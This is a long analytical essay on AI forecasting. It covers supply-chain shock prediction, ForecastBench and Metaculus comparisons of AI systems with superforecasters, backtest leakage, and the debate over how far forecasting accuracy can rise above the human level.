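Disruption forecasting has no equivalent of M5, but *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim, 2026) reports a useful small test. The test used monthly disruption indexes that other researchers had calculated from trade data for 25 countries and 88 products. A "shock" was a monthly rise of more than one standard deviation of the index's past changes, which for furniture meant a rise of more than 0.35. Language models received recent news articles and the index's latest values, and estimated the probability of a shock in the next month.

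Turtel and colleagues trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 4,972 such questions from January 2022 to September 2025, using the logarithmic score as the reward. They tested it on 452 questions from the following four months, and 10.4% of those questions ended in a shock. The baseline always predicted 14.9%, the average shock rate in the training period.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against the baseline | Share of strongest warnings that came true |
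|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.079 | 17% | 35% |
| Baseline | 0.095 | 0% | |
| GPT-5 | 0.120 | −26% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 0.143 | −51% | 13% |

The last column covers the 10% of questions to which each model gave the highest probabilities. If these are treated as warnings, about 16 of the trained model's 46 were right, compared with about five expected from random choice. That would be valuable to a company that can investigate only a few warnings a month, but the warnings missed about two-thirds of the shocks.

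GPT-5 would have done better by ignoring the news and always giving the base rate. Overconfidence alone doesn't explain this, since GPT-5's strongest warnings came true no more often than random ones would have. Training helped partly by teaching the model to start from a base rate, which it did in half of its answers, compared with 9% before training.

The test has some weaknesses. Turtel and colleagues developed the training method themselves, and four months is a short period. They didn't compare the model with human experts or with a simple statistical model of the index. An index that has just jumped may tend to fall back, and a model could learn that without reading any news. GPT-5 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so its failure is weak evidence about what a current general model could do. The trained model began as a general language model, but its general ability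 was of little use for this task until it had practiced on thousands of scored questions.

### Hidden suppliers and rare events

A furniture maker can't tell from an index for furniture whether its own hinge supplier will fail. Companies usually know their direct suppliers, but often don't know who supplies those suppliers. Suppose a carmaker buys the same sensor from two firms so that one can cover for the other, and each has a 2% chance of stopping production in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that both stop in the same year is 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. But if both firms depend on a single chemical plant that has a 2% chance of stopping, the carmaker's real risk is at least 2%, which is fifty times higher. The carmaker's records don't show the plant, so the problem is missing information.

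But an AI might find the plant in other ways. It could read customs records, ship-tracking data, company filings and local news in dozens of languages, for every firm in an industry at once, and notice that both sensor makers receive shipments from the same town. No human team could read that much. Most of this information already exists but nobody has put it together, so a far more capable system may have its largest advantage over today's forecasters here. The AI would still miss what suppliers keep secret, and many have commercial reasons not to say whom they buy from.

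Combining data from many firms would also provide more examples of some rare events. If each supplier has a 0.5% chance of going bankrupt in a year, a company with 200 suppliers sees one bankruptcy a year on average, which is too few to learn from. An AI with records on 100,000 suppliers would have about 500 a year, and could learn whether late deliveries or unpaid bills tend to precede a bankruptcy. Even then, a supplier with ten times the usual risk has a 95% chance of surviving the year. The company might reasonably look for a second source, but it couldn't know whether the supplier would fail.

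Pooling records helps much less in predicting the closure of a strait, because there are few past cases anywhere and a government's decision to close one depends on politics and war. Once the strait has closed, much of what follows can be calculated, including which ships are delayed, which factories run out of parts and when, and which other routes have spare capacity. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) describes a planner who learns that a winter storm has shut a factory for seven days. The planner could use a language model to update the production plan without waiting for the company's data scientists. At the time, the technology could model simple supply chains but could not reliably model complex industrial ones. A system that reliably modeled complex supply chains would help after any disruption, including those that nobody had predicted.

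## AI and the best human forecasters on world events

Whether a government closes a strait depends on decisions that a few people make, often in secret. The best human forecasters used to be clearly better than machines at predicting such events. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by a wide margin on questions about politics, business and other world events. By the summer of 2026, the two groups were nearly level.

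### How an AI forecasting system works

A language model can give a probability straight away, but it does much better inside a program that makes it do research first. Suppose the question is whether a certain strait will close to shipping before the end of March. A typical system works as follows:

1. It splits the question into smaller ones, such as what the government has threatened and whether tankers are already taking other routes, and turns these into search queries.
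2. It searches for news and official data, then discards whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. It looks for a base rate, for example how often threats to close a strait have led to a closure.
4. Several models, or several runs of one model, weigh the evidence separately and each give a probability.
5. It combines these forecasts, either by taking the median or by having another model read all the reasoning and choose a final number.

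The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system of this type from Cassi AI, the company with the top-ranked AI on the institute's leaderboard in July 2026. Metaculus runs dozens of simpler bots that differ mainly in which language model they use. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, most of them search the internet, answer a roughly 30-line prompt five times and combine the answers. The prompt includes instructions to write down what will happen if nothing changes and one scenario for each outcome, along with a note that the world usually changes slowly.

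Combining forecasts protects against blunders. If four runs give 4%, 5%, 6% and 7%, and a fifth gives 90% because it misread an article and treated the strait as already closed, the mean is 22% but the median is 6%.

Many systems then correct the result for past overconfidence or underconfidence. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the logarithm of the odds:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + b · ln(p/(1 − p)),

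where p is the raw forecast, q is the corrected one, and a and b come from the system's record. If a is 0 and b is 0.7, a raw forecast of 95% becomes 89%. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, reports that this improved the bots' Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Some builders also forbid extreme forecasts. Under a logarithmic score like the one Metaculus uses, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains less than one point if the event doesn't happen and costs 230 points if it does.

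Search seems to matter most for AI forecasting. In one live test, removing it made the Brier score, where lower is better, 3.6 times as large. The model was the same, so most of that loss presumably came from missing evidence rather than bad reasoning.

Unlike the hurricane models, these systems rely on general-purpose language models, and better reasoning appears to help them. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eight models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version did better in all eight pairs. This would happen by chance about once in 256 times if the pairs were independent, but they weren't fully independent because they answered the same questions. Newer models weren't always better. With the same prompt, GPT-5.1 finished slightly ahead of GPT-5.2.

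The program built around a model also improves its forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that a good one helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts ordinary chatbots about six months behind the specialized systems. Much of a system's forecasting skill therefore comes from the model's general ability, but a builder who knows how to forecast can get better forecasts from the same model.

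### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives AI systems new questions every two weeks and scores the answers as events unfold. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from data series on subjects such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. One market question asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

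Superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in July 2024, and today's AI systems answer different ones, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast, so a forecaster who does as well as the market scores zero. For dataset questions, which have no market price, it estimates difficulty from how well many forecasters did.

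Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data and code, gives the figures for market questions. The superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the market, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is −0.0220, which is slightly better. To turn these into an index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters then get

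(1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) × 100 = 75.6,

and Cassi's system gets 76.6.

In July 2026, the institute announced that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above superforecasters on market questions. AI had matched them on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that includes only dataset questions.

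The claim of parity rests on a statistical test. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The result gives no reason to reject equality, but it doesn't prove equality either, because a short test can easily miss a real difference. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's, so those systems could quite easily be somewhat worse than superforecasters. The institute says the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead.

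AI matched the best human forecasters sooner than many people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) contrasted two guesses about when this would happen. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two. The institute's own trend line, in its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, projected parity in May 2027, with a range from April 2026 to May 2028.

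The institute planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Alexander's November 19 essay still cited the July result, so the new round had apparently produced no published comparison by then.

### The Metaculus professionals and the bots

Metaculus compares bots with people who answer the same questions in the same week. It calls its best human forecasters Pros and chooses them for their record on the site and how clearly they explain their reasoning. In the spring of 2026, ten Pros and the bots answered 99 of the same questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots couldn't see. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team.

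For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bots' probability and h is the humans'. If the humans say 60% and the bots say 50%, the bots score −18 if the event happens and +22 if it doesn't. The averages so far are:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
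| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The summer interval in the table is calculated from that p-value and the average score. The bots and the Pros nearly tied, but the interval leaves room for either to be better. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros give 60% to what actually happens, the bots might typically give anything from about 56% to 64%. The bots' improvement since the second quarter of 2025 is far too large to be luck, but their small gain between spring and summer could easily be luck.

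The Pros still did better as individuals. In the summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Individual rankings are noisier than team comparisons, but they matter for definitions like Morris and colleagues' Level 5, which requires a machine to beat every human, and no single bot has clearly done that here. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, because adding weak forecasters to a good team worsens its median.

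The Pros use language models too, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The bots are therefore competing against skilled people who have AI tools and can talk to each other, about as strong a comparison group as anyone has tested in this field.

In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). Anyone can enter the Cup, and bots compete alongside people. A few weeks earlier, bots held five of the top ten places, and a bot called laertes led the best human by 661 points to 621 (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

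Winning a forecasting tournament takes luck as well as skill, and rankings also depend on how many questions a forecaster answers. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring Cup against 1,130 humans, but it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, likens Cup results to exhibition matches and thinks they don't prove that AI equals the best humans. He wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind, though he now works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

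He changed it because he now suspects that people often use judgment to save the time that proper analysis would take. He used to think that forecasting depended on judgment, which people acquire by living in the world. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed the pope's travels through Vatican newsletters.

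### The human baseline and the choice of questions

The sharpest criticism of the parity claim comes from Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections deserve to be judged on their merits. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares continually improving AI systems with people who forecast once, in July 2024. Those people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally work in teams, and research from Tetlock's project found that teams forecast more accurately.

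The difficulty adjustment helps account for the different questions, but it can't show how well a team would have done. It could also be unfair to the machines if market prices have become more accurate since 2024, because beating them by a given margin would be harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

The published index is also easy to misread, because scores are comparable only on the same date. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus attributes the fall to harder questions entering the pool, which lowers everyone's score.

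The Metaculus series is the best reply to the complaint about the baseline because each season its human forecasters answer current questions with current tools and can discuss the questions with each other. In July, Good Judgment cited the series to support its own position, because Pros had led "by a large margin" in every season published by then. In the spring results, which Metaculus released in September, that margin had nearly disappeared.

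Good Judgment also objects that many of the questions reward looking things up. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely settle from climate data. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), superforecasters the institute surveyed had similar doubts. They thought AI did well on weather, sports and finance, and less well on geopolitics, where data are sparse.

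Looking things up is a legitimate part of forecasting, and someone who needs a forecast won't mind how the system arrived at it. But the objection does limit what parity covers, because a system can match superforecasters' overall score while doing better than them on share prices and worse on coups. In its work for clients, Good Judgment hasn't found language models to be as good as superforecasters, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small.

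### Forecasts that follow the market price

Forecasters can see a recent market price before answering a market question on ForecastBench, so a system could do fairly well by repeating it. Good Judgment points out that in an earlier analysis by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a nearly perfect correlation (0.994) with the prices it had seen. It is hard to match the prices so closely without relying on them.

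Dominus worked out what copying is worth. The approximate scores on market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Market price in the prompts, ten days older | 70.9 |
| The institute's own baseline models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

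The baseline models barely beat always forecasting 50% when they weren't given the market price. They did far better when they had it, but would have done better still by submitting that price unchanged as their forecast.

Dominus then tested 527 entries individually and corrected for the number of tests. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price the forecasters were given, but the benchmark's score uses the newer price from the due date, so a system that improved slightly on the older price could still lose. The newer price is a reasonable standard for systems that can search, since they could have looked it up.

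Two forecasters came close to beating the market. Without the correction, the p-value is 0.004 for Cassi's system and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had already singled out both forecasters. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's reference point, but less so for Cassi's system, which people singled out because it had topped the same leaderboard.

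The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So copying the prices can't explain why Cassi's system ranks above them. Both seem to have added information beyond the price, though the evidence for either is only moderately strong.

Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their extra confidence improved their score on that question very little. If an event happens, a 92% forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064 and a 100% forecast has a score of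 zero.

Human forecasters can apparently still outperform prediction markets on elections. For 16 US Senate races in November 2026, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. But the races weren't independent. Superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket about Democrats in several close states, and those Democrats won, so one correct view of the national mood could explain much of their lead. The comparison included no AI system.

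Founders of AI forecasting companies claim more dramatic results. One told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. That would take almost 16 doublings, which would be hard to attribute to luck if only one person were trying. But many people now run such bots, and those who lose money don't usually talk about it.

### Leakage in tests on past events

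Testing a forecasting system on past events is much quicker than waiting for new ones, but information about the outcome tends to leak into such tests. The model's training data may cover the event. A search limited to articles from before the event may still return a page that someone updated afterward. The choice of questions can also give the answer away. If a test in 2026 includes only questions with known answers, and one asks whether a strait will close before 2030, the strait must have closed, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2030.

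Asking a model to ignore outcomes it already knows doesn't make it perform like a model that doesn't know them. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which a 52% performance gap remained between models pretending not to know the outcomes and models that really didn't.

Claims of superhuman forecasting can be fragile, as with FiveThirtyNine, the bot that Phan and colleagues called superhuman in 2024. Its Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. It beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after Platt scaling, which nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. The search engine's unreliable dates may also have let the bot see articles published after the forecast date, and the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions.

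A later system, the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leakage in 1.65% of its search results. Even that small share can matter, because one article that reveals an outcome can turn a forecast of 40% into a near-certainty. They also tested the system live against market prices, but on only 64 questions, too few to tell which was more accurate.

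*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes. ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments both do this, so leakage can't explain the 2026 results. Because this requires waiting, most of the evidence concerns events a few weeks or months ahead. The spring Metaculus questions, for example, all resolved between January and May.

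### Many entrants and few questions

The best-scoring entry among several hundred will usually look better than it is, because luck contributes to its score. One superforecaster in the institute's survey wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Suppose twenty systems are all worse than superforecasters by 0.01 on the Brier scale, and luck typically shifts each score by 0.009, which is about the uncertainty in Cassi's. Each system then has a 13% chance of scoring at least as well as the superforecasters. If their luck were independent, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. But the systems answer many of the same questions and often use the same models, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together, and the real chance is lower.

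The superforecasters were also scored on few market questions. They answered 90 in 2024, and only 57 of those had resolved by August 2026. The overall score gives those 57 the same total weight as 521 results on dataset questions, so a few surprising market outcomes could have changed the ranking.

The objection about picking winners doesn't apply to the Metaculus series, because the bots qualify on separate questions. The series has only about a hundred shared questions a season, but the bots came close to the Pros two seasons in a row. Alexander wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. Two quite different tests give good support for "equal", but the evidence for "beat" so far is mainly one Cup and a one-point lead in an index.

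### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Aid agencies would like to know how many people will die in armed conflict in each country each month. Panels of human forecasters can't answer that many questions, so researchers use statistical models. ViEWS, a project based at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, held a competition to forecast how the number of deaths in African conflicts would change from October 2020 to March 2021. Bracher and colleagues (2023), in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, note that a baseline predicting no change anywhere beat every submitted model on a score devised for the competition.

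The score was partly to blame because it often rewarded forecasters for predicting smaller changes than they expected, as Bracher and colleagues showed. The demand forecasts for slow-selling products had a similar problem. Most places have no conflict deaths in most months, so a forecast of "no change" is usually correct, but it never predicts a new war. The organizers also found that a combination of the entries did better than the average entry, which suggests that the models had captured different useful information.

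For its next challenge, in 2023 and 2024, ViEWS asked for a full probability distribution of deaths and scored it with the CRPS, the measure developers used to train the hurricane model. One of the baselines drew its forecasts from recent death counts. This baseline already reflects the tendency of wars to continue, so a model can improve on it mainly in the months when a war starts, escalates or ends.

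## How far above human accuracy geopolitical forecasting could go

Narayanan and Kapoor think people are already near the limit in geopolitical forecasting. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they therefore made the testable prediction that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

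### What would refute the prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a machine to catch up with the best human forecasters and then stop improving, so parity doesn't refute their view. The bots and Metaculus's Pros nearly tied in the spring and summer of 2026, which means the test of whether bots will keep improving past that level is only beginning.

To refute the prediction, an AI system would have to beat a team of trained forecasters with ordinary software on geopolitical questions by a meaningful margin. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the margin is hard to specify, because they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. One solution is to correct the team's calibration before comparing scores, so that any remaining lead would come from better resolution.

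The Metaculus tournament could detect a fairly small lead. Judging by the summer results Wilson reports, a lead in one season has to exceed about 6 points to stand out from luck. Four seasons of the same size would lower that threshold to about 3 points.

A defender of the prediction could object that the Pros aren't the strongest opponents. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says that Metaculus Pros are not the company's Superforecasters, and that no leading AI company has accepted its open invitation to a proper contest. Such a contest would be a good test of the prediction, because Superforecasters work in teams and Narayanan and Kapoor specifically mention teams.

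The history of forecasting gives some reason to doubt that people have reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. The AI Futures Project argues that someone estimating the limit would have set it at the accuracy of professional pundits in 1980, single superforecasters in 2010 and teams of superforecasters in 2020. The first two estimates would have been too low. This doesn't show that the third is also too low, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't measure the limit either.

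### Football games and film takings

The nearest thing to a measurement comes from sports and films, which have enough events to compare forecasting methods carefully. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films.

Their football model estimates the home team's chance of winning as

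0.58 + (A − B)/2,

where 0.58 is how often home teams win, and A and B are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors won. If the home team won 12 and the visitors won 8, the estimate is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.5)/2, or about 70%. The model knows nothing about injuries, tactics or the weather. The film model uses only the number of screens a film opens on and the number of web searches for it in the week before.

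| Forecast | Error of a crude baseline | Error of the simple model | Error of the market | Market's advantage over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final margin in football, in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 3% |
| Opening-weekend film takings, on a log scale | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 6% |

For football, the crude baseline uses only home advantage, and for films it always predicts average takings of $8.1 million. The errors are root mean squares, so in squared error, which the Brier score uses, the market's advantages are about 6% and 11%. In baseball, the market and the model had the same error to two decimal places. Goel and colleagues also tried correcting the football market's forecasts for which teams were playing, but this didn't improve them. They concluded that extra information quickly stops helping and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

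But two methods can have similar errors without either being near the limit of possible accuracy. DeepMind's model beat the Hurricane Center's Atlantic track forecasts in a year when the Center's forecasts were unusually good. Similarly, a betting market and a simple model might both miss something that a better forecaster would notice.

Daniel Reeves, one of the study's co-authors, has since extended its lesson to AI. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he writes that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is close to a coin toss, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could do much better than a simple rule that gives the favorite 60%. He expects AI forecasters to become slightly but not significantly superhuman. In a footnote, he says he has in mind only the next couple of years, before AGI, and concedes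 that his predictions may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, answers that sports are a bad guide because leagues deliberately make them unpredictable. They use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams equal, and both sides play on a symmetrical field, because nobody would watch if the tallest athlete always won. He also points out that the market's contribution looks small only next to the total error. Knowing the teams' records reduced the football error by 0.8 points, and using a market reduced it by another 0.4, or half as much.

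Goel and colleagues had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams. They looked separately at games between a team that had won at least 9 of its last 16 and one that had lost at least 9. The two markets had errors of 13.0 and 13.2 points in these games, and the simple model had an error of 13.5, so the markets' advantage was still small. The point also doesn't apply to films, which aren't designed to have unpredictable takings. Alexander replies that the film model's task is easy, since the number of screens already distinguishes a Disney blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

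Alexander's main evidence is a comparison of Brier scores. Football markets score about 0.21, which is 0.04 better than saying 50% for every game. On Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, the Pros beat the same baseline by 0.13. Alexander concludes that the Pros have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results would suggest was possible.

This shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict them better than the Pros do. Suppose half of a tournament's questions concern events with a 1% chance, such as the US bombing Canada next month, and the other half are coin tosses. A perfect forecaster would score 0.13, which is 0.12 better than always saying 50%. So the Pros could have nearly the advantage Alexander reports even if nobody could forecast better than they do. The comparison is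 also compatible with Reeves's remark about the weather, since we can easily beat a 50% guess on whether it will snow in Miami in July even though we can't predict next month's storms.

Actual improvements to forecasts are better evidence of headroom. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report from Bridgewater AIA Labs, compared an AI system with the consensus on active prediction markets. The AI did worse than the markets, but combining the two forecasts beat the markets alone. The markets must therefore have left some obtainable information unused. This result gives only a lower bound on the headroom, and beating a market doesn't show that a forecast would beat the best team of people.

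Repeated errors in the same direction are another sign that forecasts could improve, because they are hard to explain by irreducible uncertainty and a forecaster who notices the pattern can correct for it. In November, Alexander wrote that top human and AI forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI then solved one, though a single surprise at 5% proves little by itself.

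The room for improvement probably also varies a lot between questions. Alexander thinks someone who understood AI and economics deeply enough could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. That seems too strong, since governments could still restrict AI for political reasons, but such a person could presumably do much better than today's forecasters. Nobody could score the forecast until 2050, so tournaments would rarely measure this kind of skill.

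### Three estimates of the limit

Alexander then tries to quantify the limit, using a scale based on Metaculus results on which an average person scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. He puts the best AI forecasters at about 30, professional human forecasters at about 35, and Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far the best possible AI could exceed the best people.

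To show what the scores mean, he imagines a market at 50% on an event that will happen, and asks what probability the AI would give on average. The first three columns below are his. The last two follow from his probabilities if the AI is well calibrated and the market price contains no information the AI has missed.

| AI's lead over the best people is as large as | Limit on Alexander's scale | AI's average forecast when the market says 50% | Typical gap between AI and market | AI's Brier score (market: 0.25) |
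|---|---|---|---|---|
| The market's lead over a simple model in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety's lead over earlier top forecasters | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| The best possible chess player's lead over top humans | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

The increase from 50% to 54% is an average, and individual forecasts can move much more. Suppose a well-calibrated AI forecasts 64% on half of these questions and 36% on the other half. Of every 100 events that happen, 64 come from the first group and 36 from the second, so the AI's average forecast for them is 0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36%, or about 54%. In general, if v is the average squared gap between the AI's forecasts and the market's, the AI's average forecast for events that happen is 0.5 + 2v, and its Brier score is 0.25 − v.

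Even at the lowest anchor, therefore, the AI's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 14 percentage points and should be trusted over the market's when they do. Its lead of 0.02 is about half the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people on ForecastBench. But this applies only to questions the market puts at 50%. Where the market is already near 0% or 100% for good reason, the AI can improve on it much less.

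The anchors are very rough. The first assumes that the gap between the best people and the best possible AI at forecasting politics equals the gap between a three-number formula and a betting market on football and films. The two gaps are alike only in that both are gains from a new method. Alexander uses this anchor because such gains look small in Reeves's own data, so even a skeptic should grant one more of that size.

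The second anchor depends on how good Samotsvety is. The team's own published record suggests a score of 50, which is 15 above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives 65. But Alexander reports that a reviewer thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. That is only 5 above the professionals, so the same calculation gives 45, well below the first anchor.

The third estimate starts from chess programs, which can now give a top player a head start worth about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to three pawns, which he equates with three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then applies the same multiple to forecasting, using the gap between Samotsvety and the Metaculus Pros. If Samotsvety scores 50, three times that gap is 45 points. Adding 45 to the Pros' score would give a limit of 80, and adding it to Samotsvety's would give 95. He settles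 on about 85. If Samotsvety scores 40, the same method gives only 50 or 55.

Chess is also a questionable choice. Some of Alexander's readers objected that it suits AI unusually well because programs can play themselves millions of times. He answers that he is using chess only to see how far top humans are from perfect play. But that distance depends on the game. Chess leaves a lot of room above the best people because it has no irreducible uncertainty and is too complicated for anyone to play perfectly, whereas an anchor based on tic-tac-toe would put the limit at the human level, since people can already play it perfectly. We would need to know roughly how much headroom forecasting has before we could choose between the two games.

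Alexander acknowledges that some of his reference points are guesses and that he relied increasingly on AI for the arithmetic. He still puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass top human forecasters. His calculations don't support odds that precise, but they show that forecasting could still improve greatly even if its limit is well short of perfection.

### What a plateau would show

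Alexander and Reeves disagree even more about what forecasting can tell us about AI in general. In his July essay in Astral Codex Ten, Alexander called forecasting a great test case because it is a messy skill that draws on all our higher faculties. He wrote that if AI reaches the level of top humans and stops there, perhaps the human level is special, and Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI keeps improving far beyond us, he wrote, we should worry that it will do the same in other skills.

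Reeves thinks this concedes too much. He expects AI to become "wildly superhuman at most things, just not forecasting in particular". He compares a forecasting plateau to AI's failure to beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, because neither would show that superintelligence is unlikely to matter.

Reeves has the better argument about a plateau. AI has already proved theorems that no person could, so the human level can't be a general barrier, and a plateau in forecasting would mostly be evidence about forecasting. But the comparison to Candy Land is exaggerated, because superforecasters reliably beat ordinary people, which clearly takes skill. The dispute is about how much more skill is possible.

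We would learn much more about AI in general from a large AI lead in forecasting than from the lack of one. Narayanan and Kapoor chose forecasting as one of their two concrete examples of tasks where they think people are near the limit, and even their critics at the AI Futures Project think it was a good choice. If people turned out to be far from the limit in forecasting, it would be hard to trust similar claims about other tasks.

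We would also have to work out why progress had stopped. The events might be unpredictable beyond that point, or the systems might share a weakness, such as training on the same articles. If a combination of several AI systems kept beating each of them, as consensus aids do in hurricane forecasting, accuracy could clearly still improve. If combining them didn't help, that would be weaker evidence of a limit, because systems with similar training may all miss the same things.

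Alexander expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two, which may be optimistic. He estimated that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, bots starting from 30 in August 2026 would reach about 52 after two years, well above the Pros but only slightly above Samotsvety's own claimed record. They would need about five more months to reach the lowest anchor. If the trend continued for two years, it would refute the idea that AI stops at the level of the Pros, but it wouldn't show that AI is far better than the best human team.

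### Definitions that would survive

If AI systems plateau in geopolitical forecasting at about the level of the best human forecasters but far surpass humans in mathematics, programming and most other work, whether they count as superintelligent depends on the definition. Under Arbital's definition, it also depends on why they plateaued.

| Definition | If people are already at the limit | If better forecasts are possible |
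|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Fails, and no machine could ever pass | Fails |
| Arbital | Passes if its forecasts are optimal | Fails |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 | Passes if forecasting is outside the required share of tasks | The same, or with a tiny lead over every person |
| Bostrom, Future of Life Institute, Genewein and colleagues | Passes if forecasting is an allowed exception | The same |

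A plateau in forecasting accuracy would be the biggest problem for Good's definition, which allows no exceptions. Under Arbital's definition, we probably couldn't tell whether the system qualified, because we couldn't establish why it had plateaued. The system's score on Legg and Hutter's measure would hardly change, because that measure gives world politics almost no weight.

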